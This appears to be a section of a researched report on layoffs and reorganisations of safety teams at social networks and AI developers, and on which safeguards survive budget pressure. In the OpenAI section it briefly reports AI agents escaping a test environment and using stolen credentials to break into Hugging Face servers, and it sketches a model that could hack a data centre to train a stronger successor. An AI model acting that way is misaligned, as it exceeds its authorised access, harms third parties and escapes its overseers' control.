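After Twitter cut staff, its median response time rose 20% for reports about tweets and 75% for reports about direct messages. The delay for direct messages mattered more because Twitter relied entirely on users' reports to find hateful conduct there. The company also gave its smaller staff more work by reinstating 6,103 banned accounts, apparently in Australia alone, including 194 that it had suspended for hateful conduct. It did not monitor the reinstated accounts any more closely than others.

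Of the cuts to safety staff, the loss of engineers is probably the most relevant to AI. A social network that fires its moderators soon has a backlog of unanswered reports, but if it fires its safety engineers, their software keeps running and slowly goes out of date as abusers learn to get around it. A frontier developer relies less on moderators and more on automatic classifiers, so it could make a similar cut almost unnoticed. It could truthfully say that its chemical weapons classifier was still switched on, even if nobody had updated it since the team left.

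Twitter's paying customers were mainly advertisers, who dislike seeing their brands next to abuse, and many stopped buying ads after the company cut its safeguards. In July 2023 Musk said that advertising revenue had fallen by about half and that the company was still losing cash. The cuts to safeguards were only one possible reason, because advertisers were also reacting to the reinstated accounts, a chaotic new system of paid verification and Musk's own posts. Twitter did not bring back the old teams after the advertisers left. A commercial floor only protects safeguards if the people in charge respond to losing customers, and Musk owned the company and thought that it had been removing too much speech.

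In January 2024 X said it would hire 100 moderators at a new centre in Austin, Texas. The announcement came a few days before its chief executive was due to answer senators' questions about child sexual exploitation, which suggests that politicians had more to do with it than advertisers. Fines had less effect. In September 2023 eSafety had fined the company A$610,500, perhaps the annual cost of one or two senior engineers, for failing to comply with an earlier demand for information about child abuse material. X did not pay, and challenged the demand in court.

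Meta and Google also cut trust and safety, so the pattern was not unique to Twitter and its owner. Both companies were still making tens of billions of dollars a year in profit, but their growth had slowed and investors wanted lower costs. Google cut at least a third of Jigsaw, a unit that builds moderation tools and studies threats such as censorship, while its parent company was laying off about 6% of its staff. Google's YouTube let go two of its five experts on hate speech policy and two of its five on misinformation, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's summary of *New York Times* reporting. These groups are too small for percentages to mean much, but Jigsaw was clearly cut more deeply than the company as a whole.

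Meta announced 21,000 job cuts, about a quarter of its workforce. The Shorenstein Center's *Information quality may decrease as companies cut back on trust and safety* describes an "outsized effect" on trust and safety but gives no figure for that department. Its total of more than 40,000 layoffs at Meta, X and Google covers all kinds of jobs. Meta's main moderation contractor in Africa also cut about 200 jobs. Contractors are easy to drop in a downturn, and their jobs may not appear in the company's own layoff figures.

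Layoffs can end projects that still look like good investments. *Tech layoffs ravage the teams that fight online misinformation and hate speech* (AllSides, 2023) reports that in late 2022, Meta engineers had spent half a year on a nearly finished tool that would let news agencies and other experts add comments at the top of questionable articles on Facebook. The tool was lost in the layoffs, even though most of the building cost had already been spent and Meta badly needed to improve its reputation. Managers may have thought it would be too expensive to run or too controversial, or they may have been looking for teams to cut without considering this project.

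ABC17 News' *‘It’s an especially bad time’* reported that Twitch, Amazon's livestreaming service, also laid off some of its trust and safety and responsible AI staff, and that Microsoft cut a team working on AI ethics. The Shorenstein Center counted 17 policies against hate speech, harassment and misinformation that Meta, X and YouTube dropped in the year to November 2023. Dropping a policy saves some enforcement work, but cost is unlikely to explain all 17. Many American politicians had come to see moderation as censorship, and some of these teams had become a political burden as well as an expense.

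These layoffs are strong evidence that being attached to a product does not make a safeguard secure. They are weaker evidence about which kinds of safety work a frontier developer would cut first. Most people use social networks for free, whereas AI developers sell directly to subscribers and businesses, who can complain or switch to a competitor. That should help safeguards that protect the buyer. A filter for chemical weapons questions is closer to Meta's fact-checking tool, because it mainly protects other people. However, removing the filter would win a developer little political favour, since hardly anyone thinks people have a right to instructions for making nerve agents.

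Fact-checking never had that kind of agreement behind it. In January 2025 Meta announced it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and rely on notes written by users instead. The layoffs had finished long before, and the company had just completed its most profitable year.

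## Staffing records at OpenAI from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI broke up or rearranged five groups of safety staff between May 2024 and August 2026 while it was growing fast, unlike Twitter, which cut its safety staff while it was losing money. OpenAI's record is useful because journalists have followed it closely, but most of what outsiders know comes from leaks, resignation letters and short company statements.

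### The Superalignment team and its chips

In July 2023 OpenAI announced the Superalignment team to find ways to control future AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. No such system existed, so this was long-horizon research. Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever led the team. OpenAI promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites six people familiar with the team's work who said it never received anything close to the promised amount. Researchers could ask for extra chips between OpenAI's quarterly compute budgets, but managers routinely turned this team down. Leike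 wrote after resigning that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get compute. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

The pledge was ambiguous. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% to 2% for three years and the rest in the fourth. Tech Brew, summarising a *New Yorker* investigation, reports that the team received about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. Under the last of the three schedules, OpenAI was still on track when it closed the team, with three years left to deliver the rest.

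The 20% applied only to compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so even if the company had delivered all of it, its share of total compute would have fallen as OpenAI added more. If total compute had doubled every year, the promised amount would have equalled 10% of the total after one year, 5% after two and 1.25% after four. In a company whose compute was shrinking, the same promise would take up a growing share, and managers would have more reason to break it.

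The rejected requests are the part of OpenAI's record that most resembles a budget squeeze. The company had money in early 2024, but chips were scarce, so managers had to choose which teams got them, and they turned this team down. But Kahn does not report how often they turned down other teams. If they also rejected most requests from the people building misuse classifiers, the episode is much weaker evidence for the hypothesis.

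Office politics may also explain some of it. In November 2023 Sutskever voted with other board members to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, who soon returned. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's trouble getting compute became worse after that. Sutskever, the only team member with enough influence to argue for chips, never went back to work. Another source said the problems had been there from the start.

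Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and described their own approach to safety. Kahn reads their statement as saying that they wanted to put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theories about how to make later ones safe. They expressed this preference for work tied to the next launch when the company was not short of money.

OpenAI's long-horizon research continued after the team was disbanded. Goldman (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that the company would fold the team into its wider research. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had resigned that April, later said that some former members had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects.

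Goldman (2024), *Exodus at OpenAI*, reports Kokotajlo's estimate that about 30 people at the company had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. By August 2024 about 16 remained. Kokotajlo described the losses as "people sort of individually giving up", so a group could shrink by nearly half in a few months without managers deciding to cut it. The estimate comes from a critic who had left OpenAI four months earlier, and it does not cover how many replacements the company hired, so it cannot show whether the group's budget also shrank.

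### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, had co-written the 2019 paper on why companies might underinvest in safety. He resigned in October 2024 because he wanted more freedom to publish and to work on policy from outside the company. OpenAI then closed the team and moved its members elsewhere in the company.

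Altman had announced the Mission Alignment team a month earlier, with Joshua Achiam as its leader. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's seven employees to other teams and given Achiam the title of "chief futurist". Achiam resigned that July.

It is unclear how much safety research ended with the mission alignment team. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls it Superalignment's successor, and TechCrunch's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* quotes OpenAI as saying the team's purpose was to keep AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". But according to Platformer, OpenAI created it to promote the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. If the team mostly explained that mission to colleagues, disbanding it would not have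 reduced research on scheming. The team also had only seven people, so it could hardly have replaced Superalignment's 25, whatever it worked on.

### The merger and the Preparedness dispute

OpenAI's Safety Systems group worked much closer to the product. Johannes Heidecke had led it since 2024, and under him it handled model alignment, dangerous-capability evaluations and rule-based rewards, a training method that scores a model's answers against written rules. In July 2026 *Wired* reported that Heidecke was leaving and that OpenAI had merged its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety. Glaese reports to Mark Chen, the chief research officer. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, and by mid-August OpenAI was calling Jain its head of safety.

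Gizmodo described high turnover among OpenAI's safety leaders but found no direct evidence that the company was cutting safety procedures to release products faster. The departures it listed include Andrea Vallone, who led safety research related to mental health and left about a year after Brundage. That research concerns people who already use chatbots, so the turnover was not limited to long-horizon work.

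In the same month as the merger, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment. The agents had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026, describing this as streamlining before a share offering, according to the *Financial Times*. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* says the offering might value the company at $1 trillion. The team assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Aleksander Mądry had set it up in 2023. OpenAI moved him to another research job the following year, as Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime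 Ally of CEO Altman*.

OpenAI denied the report. A spokesperson told journalists, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for repeating the original story and said the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro was no longer head of preparedness.

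Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, pointed out that the *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report, and that nobody disputed that different senior staff were now responsible for biological risk and for cyber risk. The two accounts disagree mostly about whether these people still form a team. Engadget's article also mentions "staff cuts", but Constantin wrote that nobody appeared to have lost a job.

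Splitting the work by subject could still make the evaluations worse. Suppose a new model is slightly below the danger thresholds for both hacking and improving other AI systems. Each specialist might approve it, although a model with both abilities could break into a data centre and use the chips to train a stronger version of itself. Someone in charge of the whole assessment would be more likely to consider the two abilities together. OpenAI could reply that Jain now has that responsibility.

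The changes to Preparedness do not fit the view that only long-horizon research gets cut. According to the *Financial Times*, OpenAI broke up the team, whose tests its launches depended on, while OpenAI says it removed one manager's post. Neither account includes a figure for money saved.

In the same drive to simplify the company, OpenAI did close a commercial product. Altman had asked staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT, and OpenAI closed its video app Sora even though it had users, while Preparedness had no customers.

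The five changes compare as follows:

| Team and date | Function | Size | Reason given | Where people and work went | Job losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment, May 2024 | Controlling AI smarter than people | About 25 | Both leaders had resigned | Other research teams | None reported from the closure |
| AGI Readiness, October 2024 | Advice on preparing for AGI | Not public | Its leader had resigned | Other teams | None reported |
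| Mission Alignment, early 2026 | Promoting the company's mission, or alignment, depending on the source | 7 | Routine reorganisation | Other teams; leader became chief futurist | None reported |
| Safety Systems, July 2026 | Alignment of current models, safety training and evaluations | Not public | Involve safety staff earlier in model development | Same work, now under the head of research and safety | None reported; Heidecke left |
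| Preparedness, July 2026 | Assessing and containing catastrophic risks | Not public | "Streamlining", according to the *Financial Times*; OpenAI denies disbanding it | Leads for each subject, under the head of safety | Apparently none; the head lost that post |

All five are reorganisations, usually with a resignation just before or after. The company's commercial side was changing just as quickly. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that Altman's deputy, the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer all left within about a month that summer. Heidecke, Achiam, the head of ethics and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams, left at around the same time. One of Axios' sources called the departures an overdue removal of underperforming leaders. OpenAI publishes neither the share of safety staff who left nor the share who left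 other departments, so the two can't be compared to see whether safety was treated worse.

### The October 2026 dismissals

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes their jobs. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

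OpenAI said the three AI safety researchers it fired had broken its rules on sensitive information. In CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), the company refers to "a thorough investigation" but does not say what the researchers did. It told NPR, for *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), that each had violated its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

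The three disagree, and each describes a different reason. Korbak says that OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR but put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni says a manager complained about too much contact with outside safety organisations, and denies sharing company secrets. Wang says OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT department never removed it after she asked.

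In a joint letter, the dismissed staff denied leaking concerns to *The Information* about how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra model. They feared the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR or restrict what outside auditors could see. OpenAI responded that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It also gave NPR an internal memo in which a research leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included continuing to work with outside researchers.

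Around the same time, David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned and published an essay in *The Atlantic*. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), Robinson objected to OpenAI's habit of releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving its guardrails. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI said it continues to improve its safety measures.

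The dismissals and Robinson's complaint are relevant to judging OpenAI's culture, but they aren't evidence about its budgets. Nobody on either side of the dismissals says that the company wanted to save money, and three salaries would make no difference to its finances. Robinson's complaint is about how OpenAI releases its models, and would still apply if the company doubled its safety budget. The dismissals could still affect research indirectly if other staff became afraid to work with outside evaluators or decided to leave.

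### Integrated and separate safety teams

In a memo to staff, Mark Chen justified the July merger partly on the grounds that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more often, which made safety harder to coordinate. He wrote that putting safety teams inside research would give them "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches.

For example, if a company releases a model every two months and its safety team sees each one only in the last two weeks, the team can do little except approve it or object. A team present from the start of training might notice in the first week that the model is being rewarded for hiding its mistakes. Engineers could then fix the training before anyone builds a product on the model. Researchers who work beside the people training the strongest models may also get access to those models more easily.

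Critics of integration cited by The Next Web argue that a safety team inside research is less independent and has less power to delay or block a product than one that reports separately. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* makes a similar point about the safety teams now reporting through Glaese to Chen, whose main job is research. Suppose a test for hacking ability gives a borderline result and repeating it would take three weeks. A separate head of safety could argue to Altman for the delay. In the merged organisation, Glaese might decide that the research schedule matters more, and Altman might never hear about the disagreement.

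A budget cut would give Glaese a similar choice. If she had to cut the combined budget by a fifth, she could protect safety by taking more from other research, which a separate head of safety could not do. But she could also move ten people from studying scheming to testing the next release, and nobody outside OpenAI would notice because no team would have closed. Gizmodo describes Glaese as the head of alignment, which offers some reassurance.

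Superalignment's history weakens the argument that giving research its own team protects it. The team had its own name, a co-founder in charge and a public promise of 20% of compute, but it still could not get that compute. Having a separate team did make the failure easier to see, because journalists could ask what had happened to the compute OpenAI had promised it.

Integration probably helps product-linked safeguards survive budget cuts, because the engineers preparing a launch need the safeguards to work. Long-horizon research would depend more on whether Chen and Glaese wanted to keep it.

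### Signs of growth

Closures attract more attention than new projects, so a list of disbanded teams can understate new safety work. Before OpenAI closed Superalignment, the team published a paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, and the company announced $10m in grants for outside researchers. In the months after the closure, OpenAI formed a safety and security committee and appointed Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to its board. These changes strengthened oversight but did not replace the researchers OpenAI had lost.

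Some long-horizon work continued, including experiments on reducing scheming that OpenAI published in 2025. In April 2026 it launched a Safety Fellowship for outside researchers to do independent safety and alignment work at the company. That September, after the Hugging Face break-in, Altman promised outside evaluators more access.

The fellowship is the clearest recent sign of new spending on research, but it is easy to cancel. If OpenAI took twenty fellows at $200,000 each, the programme would cost $4m a year, and the company could end it without laying anyone off, by not inviting applications for the next round. Giving outside evaluators access may cost even less, although they could find problems that are expensive to fix.

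None of this shows how many people at OpenAI do long-horizon research, or whether there were more of them in 2026 than in 2023. The answer might also depend on whether one counts the researchers or measures their share of total staff. If total staff had grown tenfold while the number of long-horizon researchers doubled, their share would have fallen by four-fifths.

### From growth to a squeeze

OpenAI was expanding when it disbanded Superalignment, so it could offer the team's members other jobs. If money had been short, it might have frozen hiring, and the same decision could have left 25 people without jobs at the company. The lack of reported job losses in these five cases is therefore weak evidence that staff would keep their jobs during budget cuts.

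Long-horizon research struggled to get resources in good years, and it would probably do even worse in bad ones if lenders withdrew and chips became scarcer. But Superalignment may have been unable to get chips partly because OpenAI wanted them all for its growing business. If weak sales left chips idle, researchers could find it easier to get compute than they did in 2024.

The 2026 changes came closer to a period of financial pressure than the earlier ones did. *OpenAI Has Missed Key Growth Targets*, a summary of *Wall Street Journal* reporting, reports that OpenAI missed its internal goals for users and revenue. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, privately warned colleagues that the company could struggle to pay for future computing contracts if revenue did not grow faster. But OpenAI still had plenty of cash, and managers preparing a share offering may want a simpler company anyway, so the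 "streamlining" in July is not the same as cutting what the company can no longer afford.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much the Superalignment episode might change someone's mind. Suppose there was an 80% chance that OpenAI would deny the team its chips if the hypothesis is true, and a 50% chance if it is false, since office politics or a general shortage could also lead to a denial. Someone who initially gave the hypothesis a 50% chance should then raise that to about 62%. The Preparedness dispute should barely change that estimate, because a company might reorganize its evaluators for many reasons, whether or not it would protect product safeguards when budgets are cut.

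Kokotajlo's account of 2024 also suggests that a cut at OpenAI might begin with resignations. Researchers who care most about long-term risks may resign when they lose confidence in the company, as Leike did. If the company is short of money, it could then leave their posts empty.

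## Staffing records at other developers

OpenAI mostly reassigned its safety staff, while Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI have all dismissed people who worked on AI. These dismissals come closer to showing what a developer cuts when it decides to employ fewer people, but they don't show what it cuts when it is short of money. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are among the world's most profitable companies, and most of xAI's departures came just after it became part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company.

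### Microsoft's ethics and society team

Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* gives the most detailed account of any of these layoffs. In 2020 Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 people, including engineers, designers and philosophers. A separate Office of Responsible AI wrote the company's principles, and the team helped product designers work out how to apply them to their products. For example, it invented a role-playing game where designers imagined how a product might hurt someone.

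In 2022 the team examined Bing Image Creator, which uses an OpenAI model to make pictures from written descriptions. If a user typed an artist's name and a medium such as painting, the tool produced images almost impossible to tell apart from the artist's own work. The team warned that complaints from artists could damage Microsoft's brand, and suggested blocking the names of living artists or setting up a marketplace for their work. Employees say Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in a few test countries. Microsoft says it did change the tool to address the team's concerns.

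That October a reorganisation left the team with about seven people. Most of the others moved to different jobs at Microsoft. John Montgomery, a vice-president for AI, told the team that the chief executive and chief technology officer were pressing hard to get OpenAI's models to customers very quickly. He said the team was "evolving", with more of its work moving into product teams. On 6 March 2023 Microsoft laid off the remaining seven or so, as part of 10,000 job cuts across the company. It kept the Office of Responsible AI, and said it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI there and in its product teams over six years.

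Seven salaries would have been a negligible expense for Microsoft, but delays could be expensive. The company had told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year. At that rate, gaining one point a month late would lose about $167 million in revenue. If a safety team is expensive mainly because it causes delays, a slump could make it cheaper to keep because each delay would lose less revenue, just as safety checks in metal mines lose less revenue when metal prices are low.

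The team worked on products that were about to launch. Its members said that executives had lost interest in the "long-term thinking" it specialised in, but this was not long-horizon research that prepares for later, more capable models. The work also had a business case, since Microsoft cares about its brand. Its weakness was that in the Bing case it protected artists, who were not buying the tool.

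### Meta's researchers and risk reviewers

Meta closed a similar team before Microsoft did. Taylor (2022), in *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*, noted that a vice-president had praised the team only a year earlier.

In November 2023 Meta also broke up its Responsible AI team. Computing reported that most members would move to the generative AI division, which makes products such as chatbots, and some to AI infrastructure. Meta said it wanted them closer to product development. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team*, a spokesman said they would continue to support responsible AI work across the company. Neither report gives the team's size or mentions dismissals, so this was a reorganisation like OpenAI's. Microsoft had also described its first step as moving ethics work into product teams, then laid off the rest of the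 team five months later.

Meta dismissed people in two rounds in October 2025. The larger round cut about 600 jobs from Meta Superintelligence Labs, its AI division. The Associated Press's *Meta cutting 600 AI jobs even as it continues to hire more* (2025) lists three areas that lost staff: Fundamental AI Research (FAIR), product-related AI and AI infrastructure. Meta spared TBD Lab, a new group that works on its large language models, and kept hiring for the superintelligence effort. Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025) adds that many of Meta's highly paid recent hires worked at TBD Lab.

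Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer, wrote that with a smaller team, "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision". Saving money was probably not the main aim. Fortune (2025) put Meta's promised AI investment for that year at $72 billion. Even if each of the 600 people cost $500,000 a year, cutting their jobs would save $300 million, less than 0.5% of that.

Meta's cuts are weak evidence that distant work goes first. FAIR's research often had no immediate product, but Meta cut product teams in the same round, and the reports don't break down the 600 across the three areas or state whether any of them worked on safety. The clearest difference is that the group building Meta's next main models lost nobody, while the three areas all lost staff.

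The smaller round of layoffs directly affected safety work. The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025) reports that most of the people affected had reviewed Meta's projects for privacy and "integrity" risks (Meta's term for problems such as abuse and misinformation). Michel Protti, the chief privacy officer for products, told staff that Meta was replacing custom human reviews with a more consistent, automated process. GRC Report's *Meta Cuts Roles in Risk Division as Automation Expands Across Workforce* says Meta was merging one of the affected teams into its Regulatory Compliance Programs group.

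Some of this product-linked work was apparently compulsory. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* notes that the affected teams seem to be the ones that handled Meta's 2019 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission. Meta paid $5 billion and agreed to stricter privacy controls, with independent audits every other year until 2039. Meta still had to meet the settlement's requirements, but it could choose to do so with fewer people.

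CPO Magazine reports that the cuts included numerous AI safety staff. The other reports do not mention this, and CPO Magazine dates Protti's memo to 29 October, five days after The Week wrote about it, so its account may be unreliable. The claim is still plausible. An earlier Fortune (2025) article describes internal documents, obtained by NPR, in which Meta planned to have software assess risks that employees had usually assessed, including AI safety, risks to young people and violent content. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that some automation could help but that the quality of reviews would suffer if Meta took it too far.

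A job cut like this is hard to interpret. Suppose 100 people review 10,000 product changes a year, 500 of which have a serious problem, and the reviewers miss 10 of those. If software also misses 10, Meta saves money without making anyone less safe. If it misses 50, five times as many serious problems reach users, even though Meta can truthfully say it still reviews every change. Radical Compliance found Protti's explanation plausible, because Meta had hired and fired erratically for years while its revenue nearly doubled, and its old processes were probably a mess. It also suggested that some executives use AI as an excuse for layoffs they already wanted.

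Frontier developers might face the same choice. Much safeguard work, such as sorting flagged conversations, is repetitive, and a model can take over part of it. Deciding how to test for a kind of scheming that nobody has seen yet is probably harder to automate. A developer facing budget cuts could therefore lay off a larger share of its safeguards staff than of its researchers and still preserve more of its safeguard work than of its research, because models would replace the staff who left.

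Meta was also hiring people for safety work that customers might value. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) reported in June that Meta was hiring Virtue AI's three founders and other members of its team to work on the security of AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Virtue AI had made security tools for businesses. This work protects the buyer, so it has a stronger commercial case than reviewing whether a new feature might spread false rumours. But the hiring came eight months after the risk layoffs, and nothing suggests that Meta used the savings from the layoffs to pay for it.

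### Amazon's AGI unit

Amazon's artificial general intelligence unit mainly builds the company's Nova models rather than preparing for the distant future. Fortune (2025) reported in December that the unit's leader, Rohit Prasad, was leaving and that Peter DeSantis, from Amazon's cloud business, would run a new organisation in charge of AI models.

The following July, Amazon confirmed that it was "eliminating some roles" in the AGI unit (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report*). It did not disclose how many. A spokesperson said the company was focusing on what mattered most to customers so that it could move faster, and would keep investing in those areas.

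According to eWeek's *Amazon Cuts AGI Jobs While AI Spending Keeps Climbing* (2026), employees in model customisation, post-training, data services and information teams said the cuts had affected them. Their accounts do not mention safety roles. Some safety staff may have worked in post-training, the stage in which a developer teaches a finished model how to behave, including which requests to refuse. But post-training also covers skills such as following instructions and writing code, so the label alone doesn't show whether Amazon lost any safety staff. Employees also reported cuts in model customisation, which adapts a model to a particular purpose and is closely tied to paying customers.

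### xAI's safety team

xAI makes the chatbot Grok, and it had few safety staff to lose. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, cite two people who said that the company's AI safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025. Its job was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons with Grok. Similar teams at OpenAI or other rivals had dozens.

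The comparison covers people who guard against misuse, so it leaves out most long-horizon researchers. It also compares headcounts rather than shares of staff, although the companies differ in size. If xAI had 3 such people among 1,000 employees and a rival had 36 among 4,000 (the totals are invented), the rival's team would be twelve times as large, but its share of all staff would be only three times as large.

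In December 2025 three senior employees responsible for product safety, AI safety and the model's behaviour announced they were leaving xAI. Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who led research and safety, left in February 2026, according to Fortune (2026). That month *What’s behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (Field, 2026) quoted a former employee who said xAI had let its safety team go, leaving little review of its models beyond basic filters for material such as child sexual abuse images. A new organisation chart that Musk shared showed no safety team.

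Neither the former employee nor Field says how many people xAI dismissed. Some of those who left may have resigned, and a missing box on a chart could mean that safety staff had joined other teams. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* reports that Musk attributed some of the recent departures to a restructuring to "improve speed of execution", an explanation that was not specific to safety staff. The Information later counted more than 50 Grok researchers and engineers who had resigned or been laid off or fired since SpaceX bought xAI.

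Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which Devin Kim, an engineer, claims that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to give its leaders a presentation on safety. If his claim is true, xAI fired him to avoid an argument about safety rather than to save money. A second former employee told Field that Musk regards safety measures as a form of censorship. The Information reported that X, Musk's social network, which xAI bought in March 2025, also laid off half of its remaining trust and safety engineers because Musk wanted Grok to take over as many of the site's systems as possible. The team had already shrunk from more than 100 people before Musk's takeover of X to fewer than 20, so the new cut left fewer than ten.

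Grok's growth around the turn of the year is some evidence against the idea of a commercial floor. In December 2025 xAI built Grok's image editor into X, and many users asked it to undress photographs of real women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. Authorities in California, Britain and the European Union opened investigations. Meanwhile, Grok entered the top ten free apps in Apple's store, and its daily downloads in the first 19 days of January were 72% higher than in the same part of December.

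Some of those people may have downloaded Grok because it was in the news, but customers as a whole did not punish xAI for its weak safeguards, at least at first. A business buying a model for its staff might have been less forgiving than someone choosing a free app.

After the scandal, xAI advertised for new safety staff. One job involved building models to detect abuse, spam and threats to children, which is product-linked work. The timing suggests that xAI was responding to regulators and public anger, since it had not been losing users. Siddiqui and colleagues reported the recruiting in the same month that Field's source called safety "a dead org" at the company. Both accounts could be right if xAI had lost its old team and was still looking for a new one.

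Working on a popular product did not protect jobs for long either. In November 2026, The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team* reported that Musk's AI group had laid off about 60 people, most of the team that worked on its image and video generator, Grok Imagine.

### Where the cuts fell

| Company and date | People dismissed | Work they did | Safety jobs lost? |
|---|---|---|---|
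| Microsoft, March 2023 | About 7 | Applying ethical principles to products | Yes, the whole remaining team |
| Meta, November 2023 | None reported | Responsible AI | Staff moved to other teams |
| Meta AI division, October 2025 | About 600 | Basic research, products and infrastructure | Not reported |
| Meta risk teams, October 2025 | More than 100 | Reviewing products, mostly for privacy and integrity | Yes; CPO Magazine adds AI safety staff |
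| Amazon, July 2026 | Not disclosed | Model customisation, post-training and data | Not reported |
| xAI, by February 2026 | Not disclosed | Preventing serious misuse | Yes, according to a former employee |

All the safety jobs these companies are known to have cut were close to products. Most dealt with present-day problems such as privacy, misinformation and the treatment of artists, and xAI's small team worked on misuse. If the hypothesis meant that safety work is secure once it is attached to a product, these cases would refute it.

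The staffing records provide much less evidence about whether long-horizon research would suffer more. Nobody in the table is known to have lost a job studying scheming, interpretability or model welfare, but these companies probably employed few such people. The large teams were at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which do most of this research and had not needed to lay people off. Counting only layoffs could therefore make long-horizon research look like the safer place to work even if it isn't.

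Meta's cuts to FAIR and Amazon's to its AGI unit fit a third possibility, that managers cut whole divisions without thinking much about safety. If so, whether safety researchers keep their jobs depends partly on which division they work in. At Meta in October 2025, someone studying deception in language models would have been better off at TBD Lab than at FAIR, even doing the same research. OpenAI's decision to put its safety teams inside its research division might help protect them, since that division trains the models the company depends on.

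Montgomery at Microsoft, Wang at Meta, Amazon's spokesperson and Musk all mentioned speed when explaining the cuts. That explanation fits the small sums involved, though executives may prefer it because it sounds better than admitting they hired too many people. Speed matters most when a competitor might launch first, so a developer that ran short of money while its rivals did not would have two reasons to cut any team that slowed its launches. The people who run dangerous-capability evaluations often delay launches, and engineers who decide that a misuse classifier isn't ready might too, but interpretability researchers rarely do.

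### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic has teams for alignment, interpretability, model welfare and safeguards (its name for work against misuse), and Google DeepMind has teams for safety and alignment. Both count as expanding developers in this comparison, because Anthropic had plenty of cash and Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, makes large profits from advertising. Even an exact count of their safety staff would not show whom they would keep if they had to cut budgets, because it would reflect choices they made when money was plentiful.

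Meta's cuts to FAIR are a warning for Google DeepMind, since both laboratories belong to advertising companies that could easily afford them. Alphabet has also cut safety work, at Jigsaw. But Google DeepMind builds Gemini, Google's main family of models, so it does the job that Meta gave to TBD Lab, the group it spared, as well as research like FAIR's. Alphabet would therefore find it hard to make deep cuts to the laboratory as a whole. The laboratory's safety researchers would be less secure if managers had to choose between them and the people training the next Gemini.

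Anthropic differs more from xAI than from any other developer here. Both are young companies that build frontier models, and neither has an older business, such as search or online retail, to support it. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build a company with safety as one of its main purposes, and they still control it. Musk controls xAI at least as firmly, but its safety team had only a handful of people. The type of work cannot explain this difference, because preventing serious misuse is the same kind of work at both companies.

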